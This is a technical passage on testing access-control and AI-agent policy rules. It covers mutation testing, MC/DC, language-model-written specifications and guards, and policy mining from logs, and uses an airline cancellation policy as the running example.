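A tester can start from the mutants instead of writing tests first and then scoring them against mutants. In 2020, Xu and colleagues built a tool that uses a constraint solver to look, for each mutant, for a request on which the mutant and the original policy give different decisions. The airline's rule 3 can illustrate the three requirements this request has to meet. Suppose the mutant never applies this rule, so a flight cancelled by the airline no longer counts.

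- The request must reach the changed rule. The customer has confirmed (otherwise rule 1 decides) and booked more than 24 hours ago (otherwise rule 2 decides).
- The changed rule must behave differently in the two versions. The airline has cancelled the flight, so rule 3 applies in the original but not in the mutant.
- The difference must affect the final verdict. Insurance doesn't cover the cancellation, because otherwise rule 4 would allow it in the mutant as well.

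The only combination left is 1010, the MC/DC case for A.

If no request meets all three requirements, the mutant is equivalent, and the tool discards it as long as the solver can handle the conditions involved. This saves a lot of manual work, because a rule-coverage suite that exposes only half the mutants leaves somebody to examine the other half one by one. The last requirement is generally too hard to solve for ordinary programs, because loops create too many possible paths, but XACML policies have no loops.

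The resulting tests exposed every non-equivalent mutant of all 13 policies. For the largest policy, itrust20, the method took about as long as generating the MC/DC suite but produced almost twice as many tests (7,683). A variant removes redundant tests, which for itrust10 reduced the suite from 3,843 tests to 1,964 but increased the time from three minutes to 36 hours.

Each test comes from a particular mutant, so a failure also suggests a correction. Suppose the airline's developer wrote "under 24 hours" by mistake, and one of the mutants says "at most 24 hours". The solver finds a customer at exactly 24 hours, whom the two versions treat differently. The policy's owner rules that this customer may cancel, so the policy fails the test and the mutant is the correct version.

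Xu and colleagues generated the tests from the same mutants that they used for scoring, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds and covers only their 14 kinds of fault. None of the 14 shifts a threshold, so a suite with a perfect score could miss a fault that makes a shop refuse the tenth drink instead of the eleventh. The 14 changes include removing a rule but not adding one, so these tests are as unlikely as MC/DC cases to reveal a rule that the policy's author forgot.

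The 2020 study also weakens the case for MC/DC. Xu and colleagues made four new policies by adding rules and more complex expressions to fedora, and MC/DC caught only 57, 51, 51 and 74 per cent of the mutants in these. All the mutants it missed came from four of the 14 kinds of change: removing a rule, making a rule's target always false, making a rule's condition always false, and removing one of a target's alternatives. This is probably because the rules overlap. If two rules forbid the same request, deleting one doesn't change the verdict. The same thing happened in the airline's pairwise suite, where a second ground for cancelling hid the missing one.

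Xu and colleagues warn that such low scores can be misleading. In a policy with hundreds of rules, one weakness in the test suite can leave hundreds of similar mutants undetected, and one test per rule might expose them. The surviving mutants are more useful than the percentage because each one that isn't equivalent shows what kind of test is missing. For large policies, Xu and colleagues recommend MC/DC plus tests generated from the kinds of mutant that MC/DC tends to miss. For a policy as small as the airline one, a person can make the changes by hand, run the tests after each change and write a new test for every mutant that survives.

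### Specifications written by language models

Real mistakes are even better than mutants when enough of them are available. Cunha and Macedo had thousands of wrong versions from students. Agarwal and colleagues found another source of real mistakes for Verus-SpecGym, their test of whether AI agents can write formal specifications. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming competition website. In each task, an agent reads a programming problem and writes one formal condition for valid inputs and another for correct outputs.

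The tests fall into four groups. The examples in the table come from a simplified problem in which a program must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, and return −1 if the number isn't there.

| Group | Example | The specification should | Average number per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | Find 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | accept | 80 |
| Invalid inputs | Find 2 in the list 3, 2, 3, which isn't sorted | reject | 21 |
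| Correct outputs | The answer −1 for the number 24 in the first list | accept | 78 |
| Incorrect outputs | The answer 3 for the number 20, which first appears at position 1 | reject | 55 |

Most of the tests that a specification should reject come from "hacks". On Codeforces, competitors can submit a difficult input to try to break a rival's program that has already passed the official tests. If the website rejects the input as invalid, the input becomes a test in the second group. If the input is valid and the program gives a wrong answer, the input and the wrong answer go into the last group. The rivals' faulty programs serve as mutants, with the advantage that people wrote them while trying to get the problem right.

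A specification counts as correct only if it passes every test in all four groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 per cent. Three open models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent, partly because many of their specifications contained syntax errors. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

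A model's measured success depends partly on the tests. Including the tests that a specification should reject lowers the score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 59 per cent to 51, and the first section reported similar drops for the other two leading models. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how often smaller suites would catch a wrong specification. The first few tests made a large difference, but later ones increasingly repeated failures that earlier tests had already found. Any tester can check for this levelling off by running random subsets of a suite. If it appears, more tests of the same kind would add little, though a different kind might still find new faults.

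A wrong specification can still reject some forbidden cases, so the choice of cases matters. For example, one problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that the two numbers not both be even. It correctly rejects 4 and 6, so a test with this pair would pass, but it wrongly accepts 3 and 6. This kind of mistake doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the problem. In a sample of 187 tasks for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, it wrote a correct Python solution for 153.

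Asking a language model to review the specifications would take less work than collecting tests. Agarwal and colleagues tried this by having GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications.

| | Passed all the tests | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted the specification | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected the specification | 26 | 142 |

The judge missed 49 of the 191 specifications that the tests had proved wrong, or 26 per cent. A different model might have done better, since this one was evaluating its own output. The judge may have been mistaken about the 26 specifications in the bottom left cell, or it may have detected faults that the tests missed.

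Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, take their forbidden cases from actual mutants, which they made by changing operators in correct solutions to 164 small programming problems. When a mutant gave a different answer from the original program, they could use that answer as a case that a specification should reject. They collected ten such cases per problem, alongside an average of 756 cases that the specification should accept. This is easier to automate than collecting hacks, because it requires only a correct program and no competitors, but changing an operator may produce answers that are more obviously wrong than those of a person's nearly correct program.

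The scores in this study were much lower, from 1.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.0 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Agarwal and colleagues can run a specification on a test case, whereas Yang and colleagues have a language model prove formally that the specification accepts it. Experts had written and reviewed a reference specification for every problem, but even with the best model as prover, only 30.5 per cent of these passed all the cases they should accept. Many of the failures therefore come from the difficulty of the proofs rather than from wrong specifications. Rejections are also less certain, because if the model judges that a specification does not accept a forbidden case, nobody attempts a proof.

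### Whether a proof makes the tests unnecessary

A solver can sometimes check whether a claim about a policy holds in every possible case, while tests check only a handful. For example, it can prove that the airline policy never allows a cancellation without confirmation, or return a booking for which the policy allows one. Margrave, the program behind Cirg, can check XACML policies this way. This raises the question of whether it is still worth choosing test cases carefully and estimating what they miss.

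For any property that someone has written down, a proof is better than tests. Proving "no cancellation without confirmation" rules out the mutant that drops C, the one that allows everything and the one with the missing brackets, without the tester having to think of the right cases. But the other five mutants only forbid too much, so they satisfy this property, as does a policy that forbids everything.

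Adding properties can rule out more mutants. For example, "a confirmed customer may cancel if the airline has cancelled the flight" rules out the mutants that drop A or turn "H or A" into "H and A". Together, the two properties rule out four of the original seven mutants. Mutation scores can therefore measure a set of properties just as they measure a set of tests. To rule out all seven, the tester has to add properties about insurance and the 24-hour rule, including its exact limit, and by then the properties amount to a second version of the policy.

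Somebody has to write this second version and check that it matches what the airline wants. Martin and Xie note that properties are often unavailable because they must be written in a formal language. They regard verification and testing as complementary.

Suppose the same person writes both the airline policy and its properties, and wrongly believes that a delayed flight counts as cancelled. The solver will prove that the policy satisfies every property, and the agent will cancel bookings that it shouldn't. The earlier look-alike scenario with a six-hour delay can reveal the mistake if the expected verdict comes from the policy's owner, who can give it without reading a formula.

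Proofs have practical limits as well. Martin and Xie report that verification tools could not always handle complex policies because the tools supported only some features of XACML. Yang and colleagues point out that when a proof fails, either the specification or the prover may be at fault. These limits matter less for policies like the airline's, which has only a few yes-or-no facts and one number. For such a policy, it makes sense to prove the confirmation property and also check that property against a few scenarios the owner has decided, in case the property itself is wrong.

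## Testing rules that a language model has written

Mutation scores and generated cases are most useful when nobody fully trusts the author of the rules, and today that author is often a language model. The model usually splits a prose policy into individual rules and turns each into code. A program then tests the code, and the rules are accepted, rewritten or passed to a person depending on the results.

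Language models often get the rules wrong. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a fairly small language model extract rules for agents' tool calls from the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. The model went through each policy five times and proposed 79 airline rules and 53 retail rules, many of them duplicates. A fault would have kept 37 per cent of the airline rules and 13 per cent of the retail rules from working at all.

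| Fault | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Agents must identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools that identify customers | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for a harmless lookup | Checking a flight's status needs the customer's approval | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads a value that the tool doesn't take | | 8 | 1 |
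| The rule requires a step that no tool can perform | The customer must log in, but the airline's agent has no login tool | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and nobody can narrow it down | | 11 | 2 |

A much larger model still made two of these mistakes, and one of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools. Most of the faults make a guard forbid too much, so a few tests of allowed actions would expose them. Yu and colleagues find them without tests, by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the values they accept. But this comparison can't show whether a working rule matches the policy.

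### Rewriting the code until it passes

ToolGuard, the IBM system by Zwerdling and colleagues, creates tests before it writes guard code, a practice programmers call *test-driven development*. First, a language model links each tool to the policy passages that govern it and makes up requests that comply with or violate them. For the cancellation tool, one compliant request comes from an insured basic economy passenger who meets the insurance conditions. The system turns each request into a test, and a model then writes the guard code. If a test fails or a type checker finds an error, the model gets the error report and tries again until everything passes or it runs out of attempts.

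Passing these tests proves little about cases the model didn't include, as Yu and colleagues point out. One of the IBM researchers therefore wrote a separate suite of 61 tests by hand, and another reviewed it. The suite covers the six tools that can change something, such as a booking.

| Passages linked to tools by | Code written by | Share of the 61 tests passed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4.1 | 0.82 |
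| People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 |
| People | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.72 |
| People | GPT-4o | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | 0.75 |

Even the best guards failed almost one independent test in five. The last row shows the whole process without human help. The drop from 0.82 to 0.75 comes from replacing the human links with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o found only 77 per cent of the passages that people had linked to the tools. If it misses a passage, both the guard and the generated tests lack the rule, so rewriting the code until the tests pass can't fix the omission. The linking also got worse when the researchers padded the policy with irrelevant text, which is a concern for companies with long policy documents. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pass rates would probably be higher today.

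Zwerdling and colleagues then gave the guards to an agent and ran it on 22 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, ten times each. With the guards, the agent's average success rate rose from 45 to 68.5 per cent, and the number of tasks it completed in all ten attempts rose from 5 to 11. Reminding the agent of the policy before each action, without any guards, raised the number of tasks completed in all ten attempts only to 6.

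In all 22 tasks, however, the customer asks for something that the policy forbids. A guard that blocked every change would do well whenever the right outcome is to leave the booking alone. The other 28 tasks would have shown whether the guards also interfere with permitted requests. The answer keys are also doubtful, since these are the original airline tasks, half of which later turned out to be faulty.

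ToolGuard has since become available in Langflow, a program for building AI workflows. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents one mode that generates guard code and saves it in a project folder, and another that loads code already there. A developer can therefore generate the code once, run hand-written tests on it and deploy the version that passed. Anyone who generates it again should repeat the tests, because the model may write different code. According to Yu and colleagues, the IBM group has also released guard tests for the airline policy of τ²-bench, but not the 61 tests behind the figures above.

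### Why forbid tests are easy to pass

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* describes a pipeline that writes tests after the code. For each access-control statement, a language model extracts parts such as the subject, the action and any condition. The pipeline uses these parts to write a rule for Open Policy Agent, an allow test and a forbid test. Its developers, Vatsal Gupta and Darshan Sreenivasamurthy of Apple, tried it on 485 statements. The pipeline rejected 96 as too unclear, and the code for another 18 didn't compile, which left 371 policies.

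| Tests written by | Allow tests passed | Forbid tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | 305 of 371 (82.2%) | 367 of 371 (98.9%) |
| Fixed rules | 62.1% | 97.1% |

The 98.9 per cent is weak evidence that the policies are correct, because 371 empty policies would have scored 100. The generated code denies by default, so a request succeeds only if it meets all the conditions of some rule. A forbid test therefore passes even if the rule is missing, contains a misspelled name or requires a value that no request supplies.

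A forbid test can pass even when the rule it is supposed to check is missing. In one of the paper's examples, the pipeline splits "Nurses are allowed to read prescriptions, but they are not allowed to change them" into two statements. If the model leaves out the second, a nurse who tries to change a prescription is still refused, because no rule allows it. The test would detect the missing rule if the policy also let all clinical staff change prescriptions, because the nurse's request would then be allowed.

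Default deny also hides mistakes in the tests. If a rule grants access during business hours and the test doesn't specify the time, the policy refuses the request. This mistake makes an allow test fail, so someone is likely to notice it, but a forbid test still passes. The four forbid tests that failed are therefore more worth examining than the 367 that passed, because in each one a policy unexpectedly granted access.

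Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failed allow tests to the test generator rather than the rules. They report that it struggles with nested conditions, values defined elsewhere, type conversions and anything that depends on the time. The second row of the table gives some support for this. When the tests were generated by fixed rules instead of a language model, the pass rate for allow tests fell by 20 points. If the policies were the same, the tests must have caused the drop.

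This doesn't tell us how many of the remaining 66 failures the generator caused, and the paper gives no breakdown. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the rules needs to know, because a faulty rule locks people out, which is worse than the nuisance of a faulty test. At five minutes per failure, one person could check them all in less than a day.

### Errors that the rules and the tests share

A pass is also less reassuring when the rule and the test come from the same extraction. Suppose a model records the airline's insurance rule but omits the requirement that the insurance cover the reason for cancelling. The allow test, with an insured customer, and the forbid test, with an uninsured one, both pass. Neither tests an insured customer who has changed her plans, because the extraction contains nothing about reasons. Test 6 in the suite written by hand from the policy text covers this case,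 and it would fail.

Mutation testing wouldn't reveal this problem either. The forbid test fails on a mutant that drops the insurance condition, so the rule counts as covered even though it was wrong before the mutation.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy propose, as future work, having a separate language model or a person write the tests "to reduce the risk of correlated errors". A second model may still make the same mistake as the first, just as GPT-5 and many students misunderstood "colleagues" in the same way.

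Reference rules written separately from the guard can also have gaps. When Yu and colleagues measured how often their guard let violations through, they used rules they had written by hand, since checking a guard against its own rules would be circular. They then had another language model review a sample of the verdicts. Through this review, they found two retail clauses that their reference rules didn't properly cover, one on where a refund may go and one on exchanging an item for the same item. The guard had no rule for either. After they added both clauses to the reference, the measured violation rate under the guard rose from 3.3 to 6.9 per cent, although the guard had not changed.

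### Asking a person what should be possible

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service compares a chatbot's answers with a formal version of a policy. Language models translate the conversation into logic, and a solver then checks the result against the rules. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes a separate kind of test for each step.

The first kind tests the rules alone. The service generates a situation that the rules permit, starting with those most likely to reveal a mistake, and a person decides whether it should be possible. For example, a company gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked there for at least 12 months. The service might produce this situation:

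| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
| Works full-time | yes |
| Months of employment | 3 |
| Eligible for parental leave | yes |

Someone who knows the policy will reject this, because three months is too short. The rule may look correct at first glance:

if full-time and months ≥ 12, then eligible

But this rule applies only to people who have worked for 12 months, and it leaves open whether anyone else is eligible. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" makes everyone else ineligible. In this kind of logic, anything the rules don't exclude is possible, which is nearly the reverse of default deny.

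The reviewer explains in ordinary language what is wrong with a situation, and the service proposes a change to the rules for the reviewer to accept. If the reviewer approves a situation, the service saves it as a test that fails if a later edit makes the situation impossible.

This method can reveal both kinds of error because eligibility is one of the variables. If the rule mistakenly required 24 months, the service could show a full-time employee with 18 months who is not eligible, and the reviewer would object. People also don't have to think of the cases themselves. However, a situation can include only facts that the rules have variables for. If the airline's rules had no variable for the reason for cancelling, the reviewer would see a confirmed, insured customer who may cancel, and might well approve.

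The second kind of test includes the translation. Each test has a question, an answer and the expected result. In one, an employee says that she has worked full-time for two years and asks whether she can take parental leave, and the chatbot answers that she is eligible. The expected result is "valid", meaning that the rules prove the answer correct. To reach this result, the models have to convert "2 years" to 24 months.

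An answer can also be "invalid" if it contradicts the rules, or "satisfiable" if it is true only under further conditions. If the employee said she works full-time but not how long she has been there, telling her she is eligible would be satisfiable. Someone who writes only valid and invalid tests would miss such answers. When an answer makes several claims, the worst result counts, so one contradiction makes the whole answer invalid.

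### Where to look when a test fails

A failed question-and-answer test could mean that the rule is wrong or that the service misunderstood the sentence. AWS recommends checking in this order:

1. The translation. If "2 years" has become 2 months, the description of the variable should specify the unit.
2. The rules. If the values are right, the tester compares the rules involved with the source document.
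3. Untranslated content. The rules may have no variable for an important part of the sentence.
4. The confidence score. Several models translate each text, and a low score means that they disagreed, usually because the variables have vague descriptions.

When a test fails, checking the translation before changing the rule helps avoid breaking a correct rule. If the service misreads two years of employment as two months, it will reject the answer that the employee is eligible for leave. A tester who looked only at the rule could make the test pass by lowering the requirement from 12 months to 2, which would give employees leave after only two months.

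The third check is also worth doing for tests that pass. Suppose the chatbot says that the employee is eligible and that her leave will be fully paid. If the rules contain nothing about pay, the service can mark the answer valid after checking only the claim about eligibility.

The same order works for other systems. For each of the 66 failed allow tests above, a tester can first check whether the test's input describes the intended request. If it does, the tester can then check the rule, and after that look for facts that the rule needs but the input lacks, such as the time of day.

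### What a block rate leaves out

A study of rules in Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon, shows that how much a generated rule blocks is a weak test of its quality, though some developers use it. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* describes a service that translates single sentences into Cedar, such as one that allows the user "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500. Cedar denies by default, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule. Three tests would cover most of the refund rule: $499 by the right user (allow), $500 by the right user (deny) and $499 by another user (deny). AWS also warns against writing "A or B and C" without brackets, the mistake that the MC/DC tests for the airline policy missed.

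Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated a whole policy into Cedar. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules, and a program checked them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply. A second language model then judged whether the rules matched the policy's text. The process involved no scenarios with known verdicts.

They tested the rules by running recorded agent behaviour through them. The policy and the experiment came from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that work with electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had language models draft a policy of 88 rules and coded guards for 23 of them by hand. Their agents worked on 300 ordinary tasks, "none probing for policy violations", and on 50 more in which the user tried to make the agent break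 a rule. The table shows what the Cedar rules would have blocked in runs that already had the hand-written guards.

| Tasks | Runs | Blocked | Runs that tried to change a record | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | 167 (55.7%) | 86 | 85 (98.8%) |
| Manipulative user | 49 | 42 (85.7%) | 32 | 32 (100%) |

Mondl and colleagues present these figures as evidence of coverage. The hand-written guards had already stopped every violation of the 23 rules they enforced, so on this reading the Cedar rules caught violations of the rest of the policy. That is probably true of some blocks, because agents break rules during ordinary work. With the same tools and no guards, GPT-5 violated at least one of the 23 rules in 23 per cent of the ordinary tasks.

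But the figures fit an over-restrictive policy equally well. Let n be the number of runs that tried to change a record, v the number that really broke the policy, d the share of these violations that the rules block, and f the share of the other runs that they block wrongly. Then

block rate = (v × d + (n − v) × f) / n

The study reports the block rate and n, but v, d and f remain unknown. Very different policies can give the same result:

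| Runs that broke the policy, out of 86 | Rightly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 85 | 0 | 98.8% |
| 40 | 40 | 45 | 98.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 85 | 98.8% |

A policy that forbids every change would score 100 per cent, slightly better than the Cedar rules. The rules also blocked almost every attempted change, whether or not the user was trying to cause trouble, which is a bad sign. To tell thorough rules from over-restrictive ones, testers must identify runs that the policy permits and check that the rules allow them.

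The study contains no such allow tests. Its appendix lists the Cedar rules, the definitions of the data they use and how often each rule blocked something. The first rule permits everything, which switches off Cedar's default deny, and all the others forbid actions.

Two of these rules, which blocked 416 calls each, forbid any change unless the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed. A program checks the recorded conversation to decide whether both have happened. If the program failed to recognise real confirmations, the rules would block every change, and the block rate would look just as good. A single test could reveal this fault if it used a recorded conversation with a proper confirmation and expected the rules to allow the change.

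Another rule does seem too strict. It forbids an order for a medical service unless its priority is "stat", meaning immediately. The rule comes from the code by Hong and colleagues, not from the policy. The policy allows "stat" only if the user has asked for urgency, and a separate Cedar rule enforces that. Together, the two rules make it impossible to place an order marked "routine", so an allow test in which a doctor confirms a routine referral would fail. The appendix mentions an earlier rule that blocked "stat" orders even when the user had asked for them, which Mondl and colleagues replaced because it contradicted the policy. So they were watching for rules that were too strict, but reading the rules didn't catch every case.

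Hong and colleagues report that agents with the hand-written guards completed 67 per cent of the ordinary tasks, or about 201 of 300. If Cedar was tested on these same runs, at least 67 or so of the 167 it would have blocked were successful. Success in this benchmark doesn't prove that an agent followed the policy, so some of those blocks may be right, but the successful runs are still the obvious ones to examine first.

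Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage, not the agent's usefulness. They also warn that developers may switch off protections that interfere with an agent's work too often. Allow tests would show developers how likely that is.

### Getting allow tests from recorded runs

Yu and colleagues obtain permitted cases with little effort. They also replay recorded behaviour through the generated rules, but they count refusals only in runs that an unguarded agent completed successfully, where a sound rule should seldom block anything.

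This exposed a rule that reversed the meaning of the original policy. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the language model wrote a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time they make sense. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The model had also applied the same condition to restoring a customer's phone line, where it blocked none of 44 tool calls. Yu and colleagues look at each combination of rule and tool separately, because removing the whole rule would also have removed a useful restriction.

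Recorded runs are less reliable than allow tests whose verdicts have been carefully considered. If every change needs its own confirmation, 52 of the 239 successful runs in the retail tasks contained a violation. A refusal in a successful run may therefore be correct, so Yu and colleagues flag a rule only if it refuses at least 90 per cent of the calls to a tool. This catches reversed rules but misses those that are slightly too broad, such as a rule that refuses one legitimate request in five.

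One of their airline rules, for example, blocks changes to the flights of basic economy bookings, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it is broader than the clause it came from. This is probably because agents use the same tool to change a passenger's cabin, which the policy allows for basic economy. The earlier scenario of a basic economy passenger who only wants a better cabin would test for this directly, once the airline has confirmed that the request is allowed.

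People sometimes make a rule stricter than the policy on purpose. *LEANGUARD* (2026) used a language model to draft rules from the retail, airline and telecom policies of τ²-bench, and people then corrected them. Two of the final 45 rules are deliberately stricter than the policy, and the paper counts the calls they block separately. When a rule like this blocks a call that the policy allows, a test suite can keep "allow" as the expected verdict and label the failure as intended. Otherwise somebody may change the expected verdict to match the code, and the suite will no longer show where the code differs from the policy.

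## Testing policies learned from data

A language model that writes rules starts from the text of a policy, but programs derive many learned policies from records of past decisions or labelled examples instead. If a requirement isn't reflected in that data, it will be missing from the policy. It will usually be missing from the test data too, because developers tend to take the training and test data from the same source.

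### The usual scores

To judge a learned policy, developers normally hold back part of the data. They might train on 80 per cent of an access log, run the policy on the other 20 per cent and count how many decisions match, which gives the *held-out accuracy*. Two further scores separate the two kinds of error:

precision = requests that the policy allows and the staff granted / all requests that the policy allows

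recall = requests that the policy allows and the staff granted / all requests that the staff granted

Wrongly allowed requests reduce precision, and wrongly forbidden ones reduce recall. The *F1 score* combines the two and is high only if both are. Developers also count the rules and their conditions, because administrators have to read them. According to *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), a policy learned from a log should be succinct and precise, and should generalise well to requests outside the log.

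Researchers who know the original policy can compare the learned rules with it, which *ABAC Lab* (2025) describes as the standard procedure. A company that needs to learn its policy from a log seldom has a reliable original to compare them with.

A log is a poor substitute for test scenarios because it records only what people did. Most people don't attempt actions they know are forbidden, so a log contains few of them. A request missing from the log may be forbidden, or nobody may have needed it yet. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, examined three real logs, each containing less than 10 per cent of the possible requests. The systems had granted more than 95 per cent of the logged requests, so a policy that allowed everything would have been over 95 per cent accurate on them.

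### A requirement that the log cannot show

Suppose the airline has a log of 1,000 requests to cancel economy bookings. Its staff always made sure that the customer really wanted to cancel before they looked at anything else. They then cancelled the booking if there was a ground and refused if there wasn't. Every combination of grounds occurs in the log, and every record says that the customer confirmed. A program trains on 800 of the records and finds this rule:

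allow = H or A or I

The program has dropped C because a fact that never varies can't explain why some requests succeeded and others failed. The rule is right on all 200 held-out records, so its accuracy, precision and recall are 100 per cent. It is also shorter than the correct rule, which counts in its favour. But it is wrong in seven of the sixteen possible situations, because it allows the agent to cancel without asking when the customer has a ground for cancelling but hasn't confirmed.

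One forbid test exposes the mistake if the customer in it has a ground for cancelling. Case 0100, a recent booking without confirmation, fails because the learned rule allows the cancellation, while case 0000 passes because the rule forbids the cancellation for lack of a ground. A hundred times as many records would not have helped, since the staff would have asked for confirmation in those cases too.

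The log may have no column for confirmation (C). The learned policy then receives the same input for both scenarios in a minimal pair that differs only in C, so it must get one of them wrong.

Held-out records can also make a known error look small. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests depended on the airline having cancelled the flight, a policy that ignores this ground is still 99 per cent accurate, although it refuses every customer who has no other ground. One allow test (1010) gives that ground the same weight as the other grounds. If the staff had a habit of cancelling for delayed flights, the held-out records would also contain that habit, and the policy would score higher for copying it.

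### Mining access rules

*Policy mining* is the usual name for deriving access rules from existing permissions or logs. Much of the research concerns attribute-based access control (ABAC), in which rules refer to attributes such as a person's job or department instead of naming individuals. In *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, Xu and Stoller (2014) presented what they believed was the first algorithm for mining ABAC rules from logs. They treated a log as a lower bound on people's permissions, so the mined policy had to include some permissions that nobody had used, which they called over-assignments.

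One of their examples has a log with only three entries. A professor who teaches a course added a score to its gradebook and read the scores in it, and a student who works as a teaching assistant on the course added a score. The algorithm begins with narrow rules that mention each person's position and department, then removes conditions. It ends with a single rule that lets anyone who teaches a course add and read scores in its gradebook.

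This happens to be the university's actual rule, but the log never showed the teaching assistant trying to read the scores. If the university let only professors read them, the same three entries would have produced the same rule, and it would have been wrong. A test in which a teaching assistant tries to read the scores distinguishes the two cases, once the university has specified the correct verdict.

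Xu and Stoller rate each complete policy with a score, where lower is better:

score = size of the rules + w × unlogged permissions per user + v × logged permissions that the rules leave out

The user chooses the weights w and v. The last term gives more weight to frequently used permissions, so that the miner can treat rare ones as possible errors in the log. The algorithm uses a separate measure to decide which conditions to drop from a single rule. This measure also favours short rules and penalises unlogged permissions.

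A simplified policy score, which counts situations instead of permissions per user, shows how a learner could drop the airline's confirmation rule. In this example, the learner chooses the policy with the lowest score but may not allow anything that the staff refused. The correct policy has three rules ("C and H", "C and A" and "C and I") with six conditions in total, and it allows nothing outside the log, so its score is 6. Removing C leaves three conditions but allows seven situations that never occurred, so the score is 3 + 7w. The wrong policy has the lower score whenever w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Whether the agent has to ask the customer would therefore depend on w, a setting that somebody chose to keep the rules short.

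Xu and Stoller let the user name attributes that the algorithm must not remove, because removing them risks a policy that grants too much when new users or resources arrive. Marking confirmation this way would prevent the mistake, but only someone who already knows that confirmation matters will think to mark it, and that person could just as well write the forbid test. Doing both is sensible, since the mark protects one run of one algorithm and the test works on any policy.

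Language models can also mine rules. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) prompts the model to treat a rule as invalid if it matches any denied entry in the data. This "critical safety constraint" would not fix C, because the airline's log contains no denied request from a customer who hadn't confirmed.

### Counting the requests that nobody made

*Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin, 2018) presents Rhapsody, a method for logs that contain only a small part of the possible requests. Cotrini Jimenez's thesis describes the method in detail. Rhapsody uses the *confidence* of a rule, the share of all the possible requests under the rule that the log shows as granted. Many older algorithms also choose rules by their confidence, but a rule can have high overall confidence even when the log has no evidence for one group of people the rule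 covers.

The thesis illustrates this with a company of 48 people and one permission. Three quarters of the French employees have asked for the permission and got it, so the rule "French employees may have it" has a confidence of 0.75. Yet none of the four French technicians has ever asked. The rule "engineers may have it" has lower confidence (0.67), but at least half of the engineers in each country have received the permission.

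Rhapsody therefore computes the confidence for every subgroup of a rule that contains at least T possible requests. Cotrini and colleagues call the lowest of these values the rule's *reliability*. When T is 4, the rule for French employees has a reliability of 0 and the rule for engineers 0.5. The method keeps a rule only if its reliability reaches a chosen threshold, the rule covers no denied request, and no shorter rule covers the same requests.

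The measure also detects the missing confirmation if all sixteen situations count as possible requests. The staff granted seven of them, and the thesis suggests a threshold close to the overall share of granted requests, which here is 7/16, or about 0.44.

| Rule | Situations covered | Granted in the log | Confidence | Lowest confidence in a subgroup of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 (not confirmed) |
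| C and H | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

"H" alone would pass a threshold on confidence, but it fails on reliability. This result appears only if someone includes unconfirmed cancellations in the list of possible requests. In a company, a program can produce the list by pairing every user with every permission, but the airline would have to think of unconfirmed cancellations itself.

Like confidence, ordinary held-out testing ignores requests that are not in the log, and Cotrini and colleagues propose *universal cross-validation* to replace it. Recall is calculated as before. For precision, the tester divides the correctly allowed requests in the held-out log by everything the policy allows outside the training data, including requests that nobody has made. If the airline's held-out data contained two of the seven permitted situations, the rule without C would allow those two plus the seven unconfirmed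 ones. Its precision would fall from 100 per cent to 2/9, or 22 per cent, and its F1 score to 0.36, while the correct rule would keep a perfect score.

The thesis compares both forms of testing on two Amazon logs, a log of students entering a computer lab at ETH Zurich, and some invented organisations. For each mining algorithm, the researchers tried different settings and kept the policy that tested best. In 80 per cent of the cases, the policy chosen by universal cross-validation had an F1 score at least as high as the one chosen by the ordinary method, and the improvement was mostly 30 per cent or more. The final comparison seems to use the new definition of precision, which would favour universal cross-validation because it selects policies by that definition. Xu and Stoller's algorithm had an F1 score of zero in most cases in the same evaluation, because it needs logs that cover a large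 part of the possible requests.

The new test counts every unlogged permission as a mistake, even though some are legitimate. In the example company, the security policy entitles American secretaries to the permission, but none has requested it yet. Rhapsody leaves them out. Cotrini Jimenez argues that an algorithm should be penalized for including them, even though the policy does, because employees report being wrongly refused access but don't report having too much.

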